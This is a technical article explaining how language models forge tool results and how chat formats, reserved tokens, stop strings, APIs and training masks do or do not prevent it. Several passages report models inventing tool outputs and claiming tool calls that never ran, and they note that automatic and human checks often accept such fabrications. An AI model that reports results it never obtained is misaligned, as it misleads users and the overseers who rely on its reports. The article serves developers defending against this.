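# Reserved role tokens and native function calling as barriers against forged tool results

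## Tool calls, tool results and forgery

A large language model only produces text. It cannot look up today's temperature, query a database or send an email, so developers surround it with software, called the harness, that can. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments. The harness runs the function and puts the output, called the tool result, where the model will read it next. The harness also keeps the conversation history and builds each new prompt.

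Sometimes the model writes the tool's result as well as the call. For example, it may call a weather tool for London and then write a temperature without waiting for the tool to respond. A forged tool result is text written by the model but presented as a tool's output, in any format. "Forged" refers only to the text's origin and implies nothing about intent.

Developers rely on four kinds of barriers against forged tool results. Some chat formats give tool results their own label, which the model's messages should never carry. Many formats mark the boundaries between messages with reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for structure. The serving software, which runs the model and returns its text, can stop generation at the point where a result would begin. Function-calling APIs, through which developers access a model, keep calls and results in separate fields of a data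 structure. All four still rest on a single stream of text, and what they can do depends on how that stream is put together.

### One sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered units of text, often words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the system text, the user's questions, the model's own earlier words and the tool results. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says the critical insight for understanding chat models is that language models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they are trained for chat. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the division into messages is an abstraction of the interface, and the model reads the whole conversation afresh every time.

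The harness keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies its source. The system role is used for standing instructions, user for the person's input, assistant for the model's output and, in many formats, tool for tool results. A chat template converts this list into the token sequence, adding markers that show where each message begins and ends.

Those markers are usually reserved tokens. *核心概念* ("core concepts"), from the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models, compares them to keywords in a programming language and contrasts them with regular tokens, which represent human language. Each reserved token has its own number. In the format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, token 200012 marks the end of a tool call, according to OpenAI's guide. If a marker's text is encoded as ordinary tokens instead, the model receives a different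 series of numbers.

Reserved role tokens and native function calling do not prevent a model from writing text that belongs to another role. A prompt normally ends with the marker that opens an assistant message, and Hugging Face warns that without it a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Tool results are also text in the sequence, so a model that can continue the user's message can also write a tool result.

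### A weather query in five steps

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in its course on building agents, asks Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, the same question twice. The system text describes one tool, `get_weather`, and specifies a plain-text format: a thought, then an action written as a small block of JSON (a common notation for structured data), then a line that starts with "Observation:" and gives the result. The user asks for the weather in London. When everything works, the query takes five steps.

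1. The harness builds the prompt. The chat template joins the system text and the question into one sequence, which ends at the opening of the assistant's message.
2. The model writes a call. After a thought to the effect that it needs the current weather, it writes a JSON block with the name `get_weather` and the location London.
3. Generation stops. The developer has told the serving software to halt at the text "Observation:", so control returns to the harness.
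4. The harness runs the function and inserts the result. The function returns a sentence saying that London is sunny with low temperatures, and the harness appends "Observation:" and that sentence to what the model has written. A harness in serious use would also enter the event in its call record, its own log of which tools ran and what they returned.
5. The model continues. It reads the longer sequence and writes its final answer: sunny, with low temperatures.

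Commercial APIs follow the same cycle with more structure. OpenAI's *Function calling* also lists five steps, though it divides them a little differently, and each result includes the identifier of its call. In Anthropic's API, each response has a field for the reason generation stopped. As long as that reason is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and sends back the result. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* shows this loop in a few lines of code. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic does the harness's work on its own servers.

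The lesson's first attempt at the London question had no instruction to stop, so the model wrote the call, the "Observation:" line, the weather and the final answer in a single output. The harness had no chance to act, and the fourth step did not happen.

| Stretch of the sequence | All five steps | Fourth step missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool description | Written by the developer | Written by the developer |
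| Question about London | Written by the user | Written by the user |
| Call to `get_weather` | Written by the model | Written by the model |
| "Observation:" and the weather | Inserted by the harness: sunny, low temperatures | Written by the model: partly cloudy, 12°C |
| Final answer | Written by the model, repeating the harness's line | Written by the model, repeating its own line |

The function in this example is a stub that returns the same sentence for any city, so the invented 12°C may have been closer to London's actual weather that day than the genuine result. A result is genuine if a tool returned it, whether or not it is accurate, so the sunny line is a tool result and the cloudy line is a forgery.

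That difference is not visible in the text, because the lesson's code puts the genuine observation inside the assistant's own message, in ordinary tokens, exactly where the forged one had been. Someone who saw only the two finished transcripts could not tell which observation was forged, but the call record would show it immediately.

This problem has existed since the format was introduced. In *ReAct* (October 2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few hand-written examples of thought, action and observation in plain text. An outside environment, such as a simple Wikipedia interface, supplied the real observations, but a model that simply continues the pattern will write the next observation itself. Agent libraries adopted the scheme, including LangChain, one of the best known. By default, LangChain's *create_react_agent* function stops generation at the string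 "Observation:" to keep the model from hallucinating, though the documentation now describes the function as older and not well suited to production.

### Four forms of forged result

The London forgery is plain text in a plain-text format. A model can forge a result in at least three other ways.

The most complete forgery is a whole tool message with genuine reserved tokens. The model closes its own message, opens a new one, names the tool as the sender, writes a result and closes that message too. The forged message has the same tokens as one from the harness, so a program that splits the sequence at the markers will assign it the tool's role. This is possible because some models have to open messages themselves. A gpt-oss model may produce several messages in a single generation, typically its reasoning and then its answer, and it separates them with the same opening and closing tokens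 that OpenAI prescribes for a tool's message.

A model can imitate the format of a tool result in plain text inside the assistant's message, without any reserved tokens. The London case is one example. Another is a model that has a proper tool role available but still writes something that looks like a result, tags included, in the middle of its answer. The harness correctly stores such text as the assistant's words, but a person or a model reading the transcript may take it for a tool's output. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, cites a developer's bug report of a model that ignored the stop string "Observation:" and made up a tool response. The serving software, not the model, enforces a stop string, so presumably the software did not apply it or the response took another form. The benchmark lists the report under tools that return plausible but incorrect data,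 which is a different fault and would lead a developer to start debugging the tool.

A model can also invent a tool result in its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, as part of the same sequence. Qwen's template places this text between two markers within the assistant's message, while gpt-oss models write it as separate assistant messages on their own channel. A model could write there that the weather service reports 12 degrees, without having called any weather service, and then give 12 degrees as its answer. OpenAI advises developers not to show the reasoning to users, so the user would see a figure without a source. The invented figure can also carry over into later steps. When a gpt-oss model calls a tool in the middle of its reasoning, the harness is supposed to feed the earlier reasoning back in with the tool's result, so the model reads the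 invented figure alongside the real result.

The last form is a prose claim about a tool call that was never made, such as "the search returned 12 hits" when no search ran. It has no marker, tag or format, and it reads like an honest report of a search. A second bug report in *AgentRobustBench* describes a model that claimed to have data without calling the tool.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often this form occurs in thirteen models, all older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on tasks with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. A run counted as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the final answer still asserted a result or a completed action. The share of fabricated runs was zero for GPT-4o (on only 50 runs) and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower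 bounds, because the rule used to classify runs missed about a third of the cases flagged by a language model acting as judge. The simulated tools do not seem to be the cause. In a smaller trial on a different set of tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Much of this came from the harness, which set no stop string and whose parser gave priority to any line that began with "Final Answer:". When a model wrote a call and an answer in the same stretch of text, the parser took the answer and the harness never ran the call. Among the proprietary models, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call. The failure is the same as in the London example, except that the model wrote no observation line. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, which uses the format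 the model was trained on and an API that keeps calls and results in separate typed fields. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of models in this harness, and they are weak evidence of how often the same models would forge results elsewhere.

The finding about detection probably generalizes better. Three human annotators judged a sample of the answers against a description of each task. In eight of the 85 runs that could be checked against the correct tool outputs, they accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had run no tool. Automatic scoring can do worse. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% with crude text matching and 5.6% with a validator that checked the executed calls and the reported values. Text matching accepted answers that mentioned the right city or event title, which a forged answer can easily do.

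A barrier can stop one of these forms and leave the others open. If the serving software never lets the model produce the reserved tokens that open a tool message, the model cannot write a complete tool message, but it can still imitate one in ordinary tokens. A stop string at "Observation:" ends the London forgery before the weather appears, but it has no effect on "the search returned 12 hits", which does not contain the string. Separate fields for calls and results keep the model's text out of the result field, though the model can still invent a result in its reasoning or its answer. The call record can be used to check for all four forms because it does not depend on how the text looks. It does not prevent forgery by itself, however. A person or program has to compare it with what the model wrote, and for a prose claim must first recognise that the sentence claims a tool's result.

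## How chat formats mark a tool result

Model families mark tool results differently, and most reserve only part of the marker. Often a reserved token marks the start of a message, and an ordinary word after it identifies the sender. A model can write that ordinary word anywhere, so it matters which part of the marker identifies the tool.

### One marker, encoded two ways

A tokenizer converts text into token numbers (encoding) and back (decoding). Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes how the company changed the encoding of `[INST]`, the marker that opens a user's message.

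The first version of Mistral's tokenizer treated the `[INST]` marker as ordinary text. The software put it before the user's words and encoded everything together, so the marker probably became three tokens: `[`, `INST` and `]`. A user who typed `[INST]` in the middle of a question produced the same tokens, so the model could not distinguish the typed marker from the real one.

Later versions give the marker its own token number. The software inserts that number directly, encodes the user's words separately, and then inserts the closing marker's number. If a user types [INST], it is still encoded as ordinary tokens, which now differ from the real marker. Mistral AI says users will never inject the new tokens because no string produces them.

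Mistral also marks tool results with a dedicated token. Willison (2024), in *18th April 2024*, lists the first entries in the vocabulary of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The INST marker is fourth, and TOOL_RESULTS, which opens a tool result, is ninth. If the numbering starts at zero, a genuine tool result begins with token 8. An imitation of the marker spelled out in ordinary tokens looks identical on a screen, but it begins with a different token number and usually takes several tokens.

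### The London result in each format

The table shows the genuine result of the London weather query as five model families would receive it. Each phrase in bold stands for one reserved token, and everything else is text. The last two rows are for commercial APIs, whose users see a message's fields but not its tokens.

| Format | The London result | Message that holds it | Does the model write the opening token itself? |
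|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 | **open header**, `ipython`, **close header**, London is sunny…, **end of turn** | A message of its own | Not if the prompt has already opened the assistant's message |
| Harmony (gpt-oss) | **start**, `functions.get_weather to=assistant`, **channel**, `commentary`, **message**, London is sunny…, **end** | A message of its own | Yes, before every message after its first |
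| Mistral, tokenizer V3 | **open tool results**, London is sunny… with the call's identifier, **close tool results** | A block outside the user's and assistant's text | No |
| Qwen3 | **open turn**, `user`, an opening tool_response tag, London is sunny…, a closing tag, **end of turn** | A user turn | No, but it can write the tags |
| Gemma 4 | **open tool response**, `response:get_weather`, London is sunny…, **close tool response** | The model's own turn | Apparently |
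| Claude API | Tokens not public | A message with the user role | Not public |
| Gemini API | Tokens not public | A message with the user role | Not public |

Meta introduced the `ipython` role with Llama 3.1. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the word means "tool", and a pair of reserved tokens encloses it. The same pair encloses `system`, `user` and `assistant`, so the reserved tokens mark only the header, and an ordinary word between them identifies the role.

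For Llama 4, Meta renamed the two header tokens and kept the role name `ipython`, but its documentation has been inconsistent. Meta's *Llama 4* omits `ipython` from its list of three roles that a header can contain, but uses it in later examples. One description in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its models, gave the role its own reserved token, but a revision removed that remark. Another Llama Stack revision, *regenerate markdown with eom tags and tool role*, describes an end-of-message token after each tool result, whereas Meta's examples now end results with the end-of-turn token. A developer who builds prompts by hand from the wrong version gives the model a sequence it may never have seen in training.

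Prompts for Meta's newest open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, look more like OpenAI's than like Llama's. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the model on August 10, 2026. bartowski's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, published with a compressed copy of the model, gives a prompt format in which every message opens with a start token followed by the role as a plain word. The start token may not be reserved in every copy, since the open-source serving project vLLM warns that two other markers in this format are not guaranteed to be single tokens in every version of the tokenizer.

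In Harmony, the format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the header of a tool's message gives the function's own name as the author, without the word "tool", and names the recipient with `to=assistant`. The header of a call uses almost the same words in reverse, with `assistant` as the author and `to=functions.get_weather` as the recipient. Both messages go on the `commentary` channel. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the tool role last, below the assistant. The order of a few ordinary words in the header therefore determines both who counts as the author of a message and how much authority its contents have.

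Of the markers in the table, only Mistral's is both reserved from end to end and outside the model's turn. Mistral AI's *Tool Calling* shows how it developed, using the example of a calculator adding two and two. In version 2 of the tokenizer, the result is a list with the tool's name and the answer. Version 3 drops the list and adds the call's identifier, and a variant of version 3 named Tekken removes the spaces after the reserved tokens. According to vLLM, each call has its own opening token from version 11 onward. The call identifier helps the harness match a result to its call, but it is not evidence of who wrote the result. In Mistral's example, the identifier appears in the model's own call, so a model could copy it into a forged result.

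Qwen3's template puts each tool result between a pair of tool_response tags inside a user turn, so the token sequence has no tool role. Qwen says that the model treats tool results as "special user messages". If the model made two calls, both results go in the same turn. The tags are not on Qwen's list of control tokens, which has markers only for the start of a turn, the end of a turn and the end of a document. Each tag may still be a single token, because a vocabulary can contain a tag as one entry without classing it as a control token.

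Because tool results and user messages share the user role, the template also has to tell them apart when it removes old reasoning from the conversation. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that the template searches backward for the last user turn that is not a tool result and keeps only the reasoning after it.

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 instead puts the tool result in the model's own turn. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists six reserved tokens for tool use, with one pair each for definitions, calls and results. Another reserved token replaces the quotation marks around every string value, so that a brace or quotation mark in a tool's output cannot end the string early. Google tells developers to store both the call and its result under the assistant role in the message history, so only the opening and closing tokens separate the model's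 words from the tool's.

Two commercial APIs, Anthropic's and Google's Gemini, return tool results under the user role. In Anthropic's API, the harness sends each result as a typed block with the identifier of its call. These rules apply to the fields of a request, which the company's servers may convert into any tokens. Willison noted in 2024 that Anthropic had not published a tokenizer.

### Reserved tokens that the model writes itself

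The serving software could forbid a model from writing the token that opens a tool result if the model never had a legitimate reason to write it. Some formats don't allow this, and Harmony is the clearest example.

A Harmony prompt ends with a start token and the word `assistant`, so the harness sets the author of the model's first message. The model starts any further messages itself, and tool use can involve several. In a discussion on the page of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the developer zhuexe posted the model's output for a question about the weather in Tokyo. In one generation, the model wrote two start tokens as it produced some reasoning, a sentence telling the user what would happen next, and a call to the weather function.

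A ban on the start token would therefore stop the model after its first message, usually before it had answered or called anything. Only the author's name, which follows the token, distinguishes the model's next message from a tool's. The model's own message starts with `assistant`, so if the model writes `functions.get_weather` there instead, it has begun a forged tool message. The same name also appears after `to=` in every legitimate call to the function. To block the forgery, serving software would have to check the name's position as well as the name itself.

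Muse Glimmer works the same way. The serving instructions in vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* show a turn with reasoning addressed to `self`, a call addressed to a tool, and an answer addressed to `user`. The prompt opens the first message, and the model writes the start token for the others.

Gemma 4 may itself write the token that opens a tool response. In Google's example, a user asks for the temperature in London, and the model's turn contains its reasoning, the call, and then that token. Google's instructions to parse the model's response and run the function come after this turn. Google does not say outright who writes the token, but the order suggests that the model does, to signal that it is waiting. If so, the token is a normal part of the model's output, and a harness could not treat its appearance as a sign of forgery. It would have to check whether the model wrote anything after the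 token.

Whether a Llama model has to write header tokens depends on how the harness builds the prompt. In Meta's example of a simple conversation with Llama 4, the prompt ends with a complete assistant header, and the model writes only the body of the message. A harness that builds prompts this way can block header tokens in the model's output. In Meta's function-calling examples, the prompt stops at the end of the user's turn, and the assistant header appears in the model's response. A harness that follows this pattern has to let the model write the header, and relies on it to write `assistant` rather than `ipython`.

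Mistral's format best fits the idea that the model never writes the marker for a tool result. The model writes the token that opens a call and the token that ends its turn, and the harness writes the tokens on either side of the result. A Qwen3 model never writes the turn-opening token either, but this does less to prevent forgery, because the model can imitate a tool result without opening a user turn, by writing the tool_response tags in the middle of its own.

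A model can write a marker even where it has no reason to, because it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every step, including the reserved ones. Training keeps the probabilities of reserved tokens low in such places.

### From text back to a reserved token

A marker spelled out in ordinary tokens can accidentally become a reserved token later. For example, a Llama model might write out a tool header and a line of weather data in the middle of an answer, all in ordinary tokens.

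1. The serving software decodes the model's output into a string. The spelled-out header and a genuine one produce the same characters.
2. The harness stores the string as the content of an assistant message, which is still the right label for it.
3. For the next request, the chat template joins all the stored messages into one long string and adds the real markers, also as strings.
4. The tokenizer encodes the long string. Wherever it finds the characters of a reserved token, it puts the reserved number, whether the template or the model wrote them.

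The plain-text imitation now reaches the model as a complete tool message with genuine reserved tokens, which is the most convincing form of forged result. Banning reserved tokens during generation would not have helped, because the model never had to write one.

The template in the gpt-oss discussion shows why the fourth step is the weak point. The template writes its markers as ordinary characters, so the tokenizer must recognise those characters as reserved tokens for the format to work. Once everything is in one string, the tokenizer has no record of which characters came from the template.

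OpenAI's own library for Harmony makes the same conversion in at least one field. Developers in the discussion could not get the reserved token that marks the data type of a call's arguments to appear in messages they had built by hand. An OpenAI employee explained that they had to type the token's characters into the content-type field, and the library would then produce the reserved token. That field is in the header, which a developer normally fills in, so the explanation does not show that the library also converts text in the body of a message.

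Several common tokenizers can be set not to convert the characters of a reserved token into the token itself. In OpenAI's tiktoken library, `encode_ordinary` treats everything as plain text, and `encode` raises an error by default if the text contains the characters of a reserved token. In Hugging Face's Transformers, the `split_special_tokens` option breaks those characters into ordinary tokens, but it is off by default. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, the `parse_special` argument must be false to prevent the conversion.

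Applying any of these settings to the finished prompt would also break up the real markers, so the harness has to encode the content of each message separately, with recognition of reserved tokens off, and insert the markers by token number. Mistral AI describes this procedure. A harness can also store the model's output as token numbers and reuse those, which avoids converting it to text and back.

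Mistral's protection comes from its own software, not its models. Many developers run the same models through Hugging Face's libraries, where the template is text and the marker is written as ordinary characters. *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, a proposed change to one of the Hugging Face copies, tested whether Mistral's software and Hugging Face's libraries gave the same token numbers for the same chat. It did not yet cover function calling, which its contributors left for separate changes. A match on normal conversations would not show that the two agree on hostile ones, because they differ when a message contains the characters of a marker.

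Another setting deals with the opposite case, in which the model writes genuine reserved tokens. By default, vLLM removes these tokens when it decodes the model's output. If a model forged a complete tool message, the markers would disappear and the invented weather would remain as plain text in the answer. Removing the markers prevents the harness from storing them, but also hides the clearest sign that something went wrong. The setting has no effect on markers that the model spelled out in ordinary tokens.

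Some formats cannot use this default. For Muse Glimmer, vLLM has to keep the reserved tokens because the parser (the program that separates reasoning, calls and answers) uses them to find the boundaries. The parser searches the decoded text for each marker's characters, because the markers may not be single tokens. It therefore treats a spelled-out marker just like a genuine one, and the difference between the two encodings is lost before the text reaches the next request. The parser does, however, ignore a tool call that the model only quotes in its reasoning.

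### Which tags should be special

Developers disagree about whether the tags around calls and results should be on a tokenizer's list of special tokens. Listing a tag protects it better at encoding, if the harness uses the settings above, but can cause it to be dropped at decoding.

mgrella, in *Remove `tool_call` from special tokens*, proposed taking the opening and closing tags for calls off the list of a tool-use model from Groq, a company that makes AI chips. The proposal contains no explanation, but vLLM's code for Mistral models suggests one. There, the parser can detect a call only if the call token survives decoding, so vLLM has to turn off the removal of special tokens. With tags that are not special, a developer can leave the default alone. It fits this reading that mgrella left the `tools` tag on the list. In this family of formats it surrounds the descriptions of the available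 tools, which the harness writes, so no parser needs to find it in the model's output.

Developers who take call tags off the special list have no reason to take result tags off too. A harness has to find the calls in a model's output, but it should never find a result there, so keeping result tags on the list does not interfere with parsing.

A tag can also have the wrong status by accident. ollama submitted a correction, *fix `[TOOL_RESULTS]` added_token*, to the entry for the tool-result marker in a published copy of Mixtral. A maintainer closed it because an earlier change had already fixed the problem. The submission had no description, and it is unclear what the error was. If the entry was missing or misspelled, the tokenizer would have split every genuine marker into ordinary tokens, and the model would have received real results in a format it was not trained on.

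In the comments under Hugging Face's article on Qwen3's template, one reader asked why some markers look like reserved tokens and others like XML, a common notation for labeling parts of a text. Another replied that the XML-style tags have no predetermined meaning and that the tokenizer handles them like any other text, "probably" as several tokens, depending on the vocabulary. The reply fairly describes how the model comes to understand the tags, but it is weaker evidence of how the tokenizer encodes them. A developer can check that by encoding a tag and counting the resulting tokens.

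### Templates that depart from the format

Chat templates can also contain errors unrelated to forged markers. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* reports that users of the company's first models noticed inconsistencies between the tokenizers and the templates, and got better results with versions that had adjusted spacing.

The discussion of gpt-oss-120b is a more detailed case. Comparing the published template with OpenAI's description of Harmony, zhuexe found several differences:

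- The template filed any text before a call as private reasoning, although OpenAI allows the model to address a short message to the user at that point.
- It appeared to keep old reasoning before earlier calls, which zhuexe thought the template should remove once the model had given its answer.
- It wrote the word `json` before a call's arguments but left out the reserved token that normally precedes it.
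- The settings file shipped with the model did not list the end-of-call token as a stop token, so the model continued after a call and, in zhuexe's words, "kind of goes off the rails."

The last of these is the most relevant to forged results, because anything the model writes after a call appears where the tool's result should be. The discussion contains no description of what the model wrote there.

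Some of the reported differences came from OpenAI's library or guide, not the template. A Hugging Face maintainer said the template followed the library's output rather than OpenAI's written description because much was still changing during development. The library also left out the same reserved token. Another developer complained that earlier answers in a conversation ended with the wrong token, but the OpenAI employee replied that the template was right and the error was in the guide, which OpenAI has since corrected.

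According to a comment in the code, the template assumes one call per message and takes the author of a tool's message from the model's most recent call. The author is the most important part of the marker, and the harness does not supply it. This design drew no complaints, but if the harness ever returned a result for a different call, the template would label it with the wrong function.

### Results under the user's role

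Placing tool results in user messages simplifies the format because the conversation then has only two speakers, but developers have complained that it confuses the model. In *Function call response should not have a user role*, beetroit describes giving Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash two tools, one for sending a message and one for thinking. beetroit reports that the model kept "making up stuff" and chatting with itself in the history of tool calls.

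A respondent in Google's forum defended the design, arguing that the user role preserves the context and gives a complete record of the dialogue. The respondent conceded most of the complaint, however, acknowledging that the model treats any message with the user role as user input, even if a function produced it, and so writes another response.

A second developer described a worse case, in which the model called several functions at once and the program returned their results under the user role because the API rejected the role `tool`. According to its reasoning summary, the model took the results for a user message confirming that the task was done. It then called the same functions again and got the same results, in a loop.

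These are two developers' accounts of their own programs, in a thread that gives no date. Neither could run the same conversation with a separate tool role, so the accounts do not show that the role caused the repeated calls, which may have other causes. The reasoning summary is better evidence, because the model attributes a function's output to the user. This is the reverse of the confusion in a forgery, since the model takes a genuine tool result for someone else's text.

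A format with no place for tool results creates the opposite problem. In *Step 4 is Missing*, Cyleux complained that the template for Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, had no way to put a tool's result back into the conversation. The program could store only the model's final answer. The first answers were based on real results, but the history showed the model answering questions about outside facts without calling a tool. After a few such exchanges, Cyleux reported, the model stopped calling tools and was "happy to hallucinate whatever." This is one developer's observation, without a count, but it is plausible that the model followed the examples in its history.

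## What training does to the marker tokens

Tool transcripts contain many tool results, but a model trained on them seldom opens one in the middle of its own message. Training makes the token that opens a result slightly less likely at nearly every position in the model's messages, though usually not directly after a tool call.

### How a marker becomes improbable

Developers commonly teach a model a chat format by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each next token in example conversations. At every position, the model gives each token *k* in its vocabulary a score, called a logit and written z_k. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities p_k that add up to one. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a page in the documentation for its TRL training library, defines the loss L as the sum over all positions of −log p of the target, the token that actually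 comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce L.

Differentiating −log p gives the effect on each logit at a single position:

- ∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 if token *k* is the target
- ∂L/∂z_k = p_k if it is any other token

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so the target's logit rises and every other logit falls. Suppose the next word of an answer is "sunny", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "sunny", 0.3 to "cloudy" and 0.001 to the result marker. The gradients are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.001, so the logit for "sunny" rises, the logit for "cloudy" falls considerably, and the marker's logit falls slightly. The marker is never the target inside an assistant message, so training lowers its logit at every position there.

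Training pushes the marker's logit down more weakly as the marker's probability, p, falls. If the logit could move freely, in steps proportional to its gradient, each training position would add roughly the same amount to 1/p. Lowering p from one in ten to one in a hundred would take 90 units of training, and from one in a million to one in ten million would take nine million. Real logits don't move freely because all positions share the same weights, and common optimizers such as AdamW enlarge small gradients, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its speed. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

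All this assumes that the model never has to write the marker. That is true of Mistral's token for opening a tool result. In OpenAI's Harmony format, the model is trained to write the start token whenever it opens another message, so it has to learn which author's name may follow that token. Training lowers the probability of the tool's name at that position but raises it inside every call, where the name follows `to=`. If Gemma 4 does write the token that opens a tool response, as Google's example suggests, training on that format raises the token's probability after each call.

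### Tokens left out of the loss

The gradient above applies only at positions that count toward the loss, and developers usually exclude tool results from it. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains a model to work on images by writing code, multiplies the loss at each position by a number m_t, which is 1 for the model's reasoning and tool calls and 0 for the user's words and the tools' output. The model still reads the masked tokens, those with m_t = 0, and uses them to predict later ones. But where the target is masked, the gradient is zero for every logit, so training at that position neither raises nor lowers the marker's probability.

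Other recent reports also exclude tool results from the loss. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) keeps tool outputs in the context of its 30,395 training demonstrations but doesn't train the model to predict them. *FaithEyes* (2026) masks everything its image tools return, so that the model learns to write code and answers rather than guess the tools' output. It also masks the model's own first attempt in examples where that attempt is deliberately wrong and a correct one follows. *AgentTune* (2026) assigns a loss weight of 0 to tool results, 1 to reasoning and ordinary text, and 2 to tool calls, because a malformed call does more damage than imprecise prose.

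Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, normally follows the same rule. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states the rule as training on exactly the tokens the model produced, which excludes the tool's response. These sources are all research projects and open tools, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies train large commercial models.

### The position after a call

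In Mistral AI's example transcript, a tool call ends with the end-of-turn token, and the token that opens the result comes next. The table shows the London weather query in this format and what fine-tuning would do at each step.

| Next token in the transcript | Tool results masked | Whole conversation in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Call to `get_weather` | Model learns to write it | Model learns to write it |
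| End-of-turn token after the call | Model learns to write it | Model learns to write it |
| Token that opens the result | No training signal | Model learns to write it |
| "London is sunny…" and the closing token | No training signal | Model learns to write it |
| Final answer | Model learns to write it | Model learns to write it |

Fine-tuning lowers the probability of the result marker in the middle of a call or an answer, where it would be a wrong prediction. The marker is correct right after the end-of-turn token, but masking removes that position from the loss, so fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to write the marker there or to avoid it.

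The exact boundary between trained and masked tokens depends on the format. *Add assistant mask support to Qwen3-4B*, an unmerged proposal by waleko, shows the mask for a short conversation token by token. The end-of-turn token and the line break after it count toward the loss, but the start-of-turn token that comes next does not. If generation continues past the end of a turn, a model trained with this mask has learned to write the line break but has no training on what follows. The example contains no tool calls, but in Qwen3's format a tool result sits in a user turn, which opens with the same start-of-turn token.

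Hugging Face's training template for the LFM2 models puts the boundary in the same place. The assistant header is outside the trained span because the harness supplies it. The end-of-turn token is inside because the model "must learn to produce and to stop on" it. However, the model can only learn to produce the token. The serving software has to stop generation there, and if it doesn't, the model continues from a position that fine-tuning hasn't prepared it for.

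Although the model's behavior there is unconstrained, its probabilities still depend on pretraining, the positions it did train on, and the conversation so far. The weights that make the marker unlikely elsewhere may also make it unlikely here. Earlier tool results in the conversation make it more likely, because each one directly follows a call. The gradient argument doesn't show which influence is stronger. It is consistent with zhuexe's report of a gpt-oss model that went wrong after its calls because the settings file omitted the end-of-call token. If OpenAI masks tool messages, that model was generating text at positions it had not been trained on.

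### When tool results count toward the loss

A developer can easily train a model on tool results by accident. In TRL, `assistant_only_loss`, the option that restricts the loss to assistant messages, is off by default. Hugging Face says that the loss for a conversational dataset then covers the entire sequence. It also tells developers to include tool messages in each conversation of a tool-calling dataset, so a developer who does this and leaves the option off trains the model to write both tool results and marker tokens. Datasets split into a prompt and a completion are safer because the loss covers only the completion by default, but a completion that runs from a tool call to the final answer still includes the tool result.

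The option requires a chat template that marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. Qwen3's original template did not, and the mask that waleko printed before the proposed change is all zeros. TRL now substitutes a suitable template for many models. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists the model families supported in TRL 1.7, and Gemma 4 is not among them. Gemma 4's format is awkward to handle by hand because the tool result sits inside the model's own turn, so a developer who marked the whole turn as the assistant's text would also train on the result.

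A mask can also be inverted. In *AgentTune*, "true" excludes a token from the loss, while in TRL's completion mask it includes the token, and *AgentTune* warns about the difference. Someone who confused the two would train the model on tool outputs and leave out everything it was supposed to learn.

If the loss covers the whole conversation, the marker becomes a training target. In Mistral's format it always follows the end of a call, so training pushes its probability toward 1 there, while still lowering it inside the model's messages. The model also learns to write the result itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in post-training, warns that this teaches a model "to hallucinate the environment". A web agent would invent page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool. The guide adds that the loss still falls smoothly, so a developer watching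 it sees nothing wrong.

Learning to predict tool output does reduce the average loss, as any other successful prediction would. But the gradient argument doesn't support the claim that the model will stop calling the tool. If every result in the training data follows a real call, the model still learns to write the call first. It also learns to continue fluently with a result, which becomes a forged result when the serving software fails to stop the model after the call.

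In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) deliberately trained on tool output. Their agents type commands into a terminal. The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and added a small loss for predicting the terminal's output. They then tested the models' predictions of the output in 2,168 transcripts from a stronger model. For Qwen3-8B, on tasks like those in training, the loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from about 75% to 93%. The loss fell less on two less familiar sets of tasks, from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. GRPO alone, which leaves the output out of the loss, barely changed these figures.

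Before either kind of training, Qwen3-8B could already predict most terminal output (75%), at least when it had the real preceding tokens. Masking avoids strengthening this ability but does not remove it.

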